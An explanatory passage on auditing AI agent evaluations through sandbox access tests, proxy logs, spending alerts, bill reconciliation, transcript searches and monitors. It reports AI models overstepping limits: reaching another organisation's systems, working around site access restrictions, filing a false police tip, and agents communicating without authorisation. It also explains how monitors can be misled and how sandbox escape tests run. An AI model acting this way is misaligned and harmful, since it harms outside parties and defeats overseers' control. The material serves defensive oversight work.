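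### Testing what the sandbox can reach

To find out whether a sandbox follows its intended rules, the operator can run a test program inside it. The program tries connections that should work and others that should fail. It has to use the same account, container image and network as the agent, because otherwise the results describe a different sandbox. The booking-site company might get these results:

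| Connection tried from the sandbox | Intended result | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proxy, with the run's session token | Works | Works |
| The proxy, without a token | Fails | Fails |
| The proxy, asking for a model outside the task | Fails | Works |
| The model provider, without using the proxy | Fails | Fails |
| The cloud machine's metadata service | Fails | Works |

The proxy needs to check which model is requested, since a program in the sandbox could currently use the most expensive one in the account. The operator also has to block access to the metadata service. The test of the permitted connection is useful because it can reveal a broken test program. If the program were broken, every connection would fail, and the sandbox would appear to block everything it should.

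Anthropic's rules require outside evaluators to do a configuration check before every evaluation. Anthropic also asks them to have the model they are about to test review the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to get out, under close human supervision. For this test, the evaluator disconnects the internet and ideally puts the sandbox inside a second one. The model is instructed to stop and report if it gets out.

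Anthropic recommends extensive trial runs before an evaluation, because some evaluations involve thousands of runs. If models find a weakness in one run out of 1,000, a trial of 100 runs has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, but the chance that at least one model finds it in an evaluation of 5,000 runs is over 99 percent. Because even a careful trial can miss such a weakness, the operator still needs to monitor the evaluation runs.

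To reduce unexpected behaviour, evaluators should also follow the rules' advice to confirm that each task is solvable, since agents often look for other ways to finish a task they can't complete. The rules also advise phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If the network is misconfigured, the instruction is still correct, but the claim of no access is false and may lead the model to mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

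### Logging calls and setting alerts

A useful log connects each model call to a run and to the person who started it. It also records the time, the program or tool that made the call, the credential, the model, the cost, and any extra functions used, such as web search. The inference proxy is a good place to write this log because it is normally out of reach of code in the sandbox. A harness inside the sandbox can keep its own log, but other programs there may be able to change it.

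Spending alerts work best when ordinary use is low and steady. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small development company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026, somebody used its compromised key to run up about $82,300 in roughly two days, or more than $1,700 an hour. At that rate, spending would pass a $50-a-day alert threshold in under two minutes, although the alert might arrive later if the provider's usage figures lag. A company without night staff also needs a cap that stops spending automatically.

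Spending alerts won't catch brief use of a restricted model, so an operator also needs alerts for calls that go to a model outside the run's list, come from an unfamiliar address, occur after the run has ended, or come from a caller that isn't in the inventory. These events should be very rare in a well-configured system, so even one is worth investigating.

People also have to take alerts seriously. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At OpenAI, a team noticed unauthorised communication between agents in late May 2026 but didn't escalate it. A letter to Anthropic from a member of the US Congress (Casar, 2026) cites the OpenAI case and asks whether Anthropic's staff or its evaluation partner had also seen early signs. Each alert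 should name a person who has to respond, and operators should fix or remove alerts that are usually wrong.

For outside cyber evaluations, Anthropic also wants an automated monitor to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout each run. The monitor needs a description of what the exercise permits. If the model goes beyond that, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic has added to its own evaluations a similar classifier that blocks such actions before they take effect.

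A live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene in the incidents Anthropic has disclosed. Anthropic reports in a September assessment that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour when it tested them against these incidents. However, Anthropic built the monitors after discovering most of the incidents, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch an unfamiliar problem. Anthropic also found that a model's mistaken reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, while in another case the reasoning was the main sign that something was wrong. Operators should therefore check a model's actions both with and without its reasoning.

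### Comparing the harness's count with the provider's bill

An operator can compare the calls recorded by the harness with those billed by the provider, much as an accountant reconciles a company's books with its bank statement. Alerts depend on the operator having thought of a problem beforehand, but this comparison can also reveal calls that nobody anticipated.

Suppose the booking-site company's harness recorded 12,000 calls on a Tuesday and the provider billed 13,500. An engineer investigates the gap of 1,500 and finds the following:

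| Explanation | Extra calls on the bill | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harness repeated some requests after a timeout but recorded each only once | 640 | The provider's records show identical requests seconds apart |
| The provider's day begins at a different hour | 210 | The difference disappears when both records use the same time zone |
| A run crashed before the harness saved its log | 180 | The proxy's log contains the calls |
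| The summarising tool uses the same account | 330 | The tool has its own log of the calls |
| Unexplained | 140 | None yet |

The 140 unexplained calls are only about 1 percent of the calls on the bill, but they could make up much more of the cost. If ordinary calls cost three cents each and the unexplained ones went to a model that costs $1.50 per call, the unexplained calls would account for $210 of a $611 bill, or just over a third. A reconciliation should therefore compare costs and models as well as the number of calls.

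The proxy's log can help show where the 140 calls came from. If they went through the proxy, a program in one of the sandboxes probably made them, and the session token shows which run it belonged to. If they didn't, someone may be using the account key directly, and the company should replace it immediately, without waiting to find out who has it.

It also needs an explanation if the harness recorded more calls than the provider billed. Some calls may have failed before they reached the provider. But a project's settings may also have redirected requests away from the provider to a different address, as in the Claude Code flaw that Check Point's researchers reported.

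Totals can match even when something is wrong, because 500 redirected calls and 500 calls by a thief would cancel out. Matching individual requests avoids this, if the provider gives each one an identifier that the harness can record. Reconciliation covers only accounts whose usage the operator can see. If an agent uses an outsider's key, as in the Cowork file uploads, the calls appear in the outsider's account.

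### Three weeks of theft at METR

Heavy use of a stolen key can continue without anyone noticing, as happened at METR. In March 2026, a METR researcher was controlling agents on a personal cloud machine through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the internet, behind a Google login. But the application, which an AI model had written for the researcher, had a fault that silently turned off the login check. For several days, anyone who found the dashboard could use it.

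The machine held a key to METR's account for public models. METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard by searching recently registered websites for names related to AI agents. The attacker then got the key from one of the agents and used it for three weeks. The stolen credits were worth about $600,000 in total, or around $28,600 a day.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

1. Its evaluations routinely use large amounts of text, and staff were used to odd errors and warnings about usage limits, many of which didn't reflect heavy use.
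2. Its internal usage dashboard didn't show all users when requests were running into those limits.
3. The credits were free, so METR had no natural ceiling on spending, and this kind of key had no option for setting one.

A spending alert might not have helped much, even if the key had supported one. If an organisation's normal use varies between $20,000 and $100,000 a day, an extra $28,600 will often look like a busy day. Comparing the usage with METR's own list of evaluations would have worked better, because the thief's calls didn't belong to any of them. At the average rate, a weekly comparison would have limited the loss to about $200,000, and a daily one to about $28,600. This assumes the model developer could provide detailed usage figures for free credits.

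METR eventually realised that the increase wasn't part of an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's machine. It immediately revoked all of their access, replaced every credential on the machine, wiped their laptop and informed the model developer. METR and its security consultant, Calif, investigated and found no compromise beyond the one key.

Afterwards, METR clarified and expanded its rules about putting its credentials on machines it doesn't own. It also introduced a security review for researchers who want to put an application online, extended its monitoring, worked to remove meaningless alerts, and added spending alerts to keys that support them. The rules about outside machines probably address the cause most directly, because an inventory of METR's own machines wouldn't have included this one.

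A separate exposure in May 2026 involved data rather than a key. A bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have given outsiders unpublished evaluation results, some of them from sensitive models and stored there by mistake. METR took the service offline when it learned that attackers, who may have been looking for access to frontier models, had probed it. A few days later it restored the service without noticing the bug, which an independent researcher reported. METR found no indication that the attackers had discovered the bug. Operators should repeat their access tests whenever they put a service back online.

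### Searching 481 million transcripts

Logs also let an operator look for incidents months later. Anthropic did this with its transcripts, which record the model's reasoning, tool calls and results in each run. Its first search covered 141,006 cyber evaluation runs and began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. By the next day, Anthropic had found the three incidents it made public that month.

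Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because it wanted to disclose its findings quickly. The search missed another set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to another organisation's systems. The earliest known incident was therefore about three months older than Anthropic had first reported, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

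The model's repeated attempts to stop were a clear warning sign in the January run. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept the run going, and it tried to give up seven more times. An alert for such repeated attempts would have been simple to build. Checking beforehand that the task was solvable might not have helped, because the model made it impossible during the run.

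Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, including transcripts from training, sub-agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

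Reviewing a small sample is a poor way to find rare incidents, so a search for them has to cover every run. Sampling can estimate how often a common problem occurs. Anthropic says that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 10 percent sample would have had about a 47 percent chance of including at least one of those six. Two of the incidents involved only one run each, so the chance of including at least one run from each incident would have been about one in 290.

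Covering every run is affordable only if a cheap first stage selects which transcripts a model reviews. At two cents per transcript, reviewing all 481 million would cost about $9.6 million, compared with $184,000 for the 9.2 million that the first stage selected. The first stage needs good selection criteria because the model never reviews the transcripts it leaves out.

What a clean result means also depends on the search criteria. Anthropic searched for internet access, so its result is little evidence about unintended use of a model through a permitted connection. Finding such use would require looking for unexpected models, credentials or callers. Even then, transcripts might not contain the evidence, because a person who uses a stolen key from another computer leaves no record in the operator's harness. To find that use, the operator would have to search the API's own logs.

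Lesser incidents could also fall below Anthropic's threshold for severity. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. The police system treated it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and notified the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic had published its assessment of the large search almost three weeks before it discovered the tip. The search may not have included the test, or its reviewers may have missed the submission or considered it less serious.

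Anthropic found the false tip during an ongoing review of how its models had behaved on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the models had also submitted real forms and worked around access restrictions, including on government sites. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones, but a search limited to severe harm can miss behaviour like this that an operator would want to correct.

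Network logs could have revealed the problem with much less effort. If an environment isn't supposed to have internet access, a single outgoing connection to a public address is enough to show that something is wrong, and no model has to interpret it. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. Casar asks in the letter whether anyone had collected those logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The second question is as important as the first, because logs provide no warning unless someone checks them.

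The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could afford such an investigation. It also points out that duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it, so a company that searches less may have less to report. Both points are fair, but most operators have far fewer transcripts and could search them all for much less. A small company with 20,000 transcripts could have a model review them all for $400, at the same price of two cents each.

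### What the records miss and what they cost

Anthropic acknowledges that security software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, but the operator can still record model calls at the proxy and connections at a firewall outside it. These records show which services the agent contacted but not what it did with files inside the virtual machine, so the operator also needs to send logs out while the agent is working. Monitoring at Anthropic covers internal traffic unevenly.

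Complete logs also create risks, because prompts can contain source code, customers' personal details and sometimes keys. METR's exposure in May came from a store of transcripts, so attackers may look for the same records that investigators use. An operator should limit access to the logs and remove keys from them before storage.

Storing the full text of requests can be expensive because a harness may resend the whole conversation each time. At 200 kilobytes per request, the 13,500 calls in the reconciliation example would take up 2.7 gigabytes a day, or almost a terabyte a year. A 500-byte entry for each call, with the time, caller, model and cost, would take up about 2.5 gigabytes a year. The operator could keep these entries for a long time and delete the full text sooner. Storing only the text that each request adds to the conversation would also save a lot of space.

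The known incidents suggest keeping the short log entries for at least a year. The theft at METR lasted three weeks, but Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and probably would never have found it if it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days. Short entries can show unexpected callers and models, but an investigator usually needs the full text to judge whether a conversation was harmful. Each operator has to weigh the benefit of keeping the full text against the privacy of the people whose information is in it.

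A provider that monitors its customers faces the same trade-off, since some attacks become visible only across many requests. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service meant to find such patterns while the customer keeps the records. Abdullahi describes the process in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Prompts and answers go to storage that the customer controls and encrypts, and an automated system flags transcripts that suggest misuse. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports on the case to Anthropic, which can't read the conversations.

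This is a sensible compromise for a company with a capable security team. A smaller customer may have nobody with the time or skill to judge the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic can't do it for them. The customer also pays its cloud provider for storage, data operations and managing the encryption keys. If someone on the security team is behind the misuse, the people reviewing the evidence may have a reason not to report it.

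### Controls on Anthropic's internal inference

Auditing can find an agent that runs without the proper safeguards, but it is better to prevent the agent from starting. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it was building controls on its internal inference so that employees couldn't accidentally run agents with weaker protections than those it had just introduced. Such controls could help close gaps like the unlogged sub-agents described earlier.

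The model service could enforce this kind of control by refusing calls that don't come from an approved environment. A launcher could start each agent with the required monitoring and give it a token that proves this. An agent started any other way would have no valid token, so it couldn't use the model. The logs would also be more complete, because every successful call would belong to a known run. But employees doing unusual research would need exceptions, and each exception should have an owner and an expiry date so that it doesn't become another forgotten route.

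Anthropic added in its September assessment that it was running an extra classifier over its internal API usage to look for incidents like the four it had found. It works after the fact, so it can help people notice a problem sooner but can't stop the first harmful action.

By October, Anthropic had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the restriction will stay until Anthropic is confident it can control and track what its agents do. The company also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with strong isolation and to check them more often with safety classifiers.

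Central infrastructure would make prevention and auditing easier, since Anthropic could apply one set of rules and collect the logs in one place. It would also need more protection, because a single wrong setting could affect every agent that runs there. Anthropic could test for such a mistake the same way as in a single sandbox, by starting an agent under supervision without the required safeguards and confirming that the model service refuses its calls.
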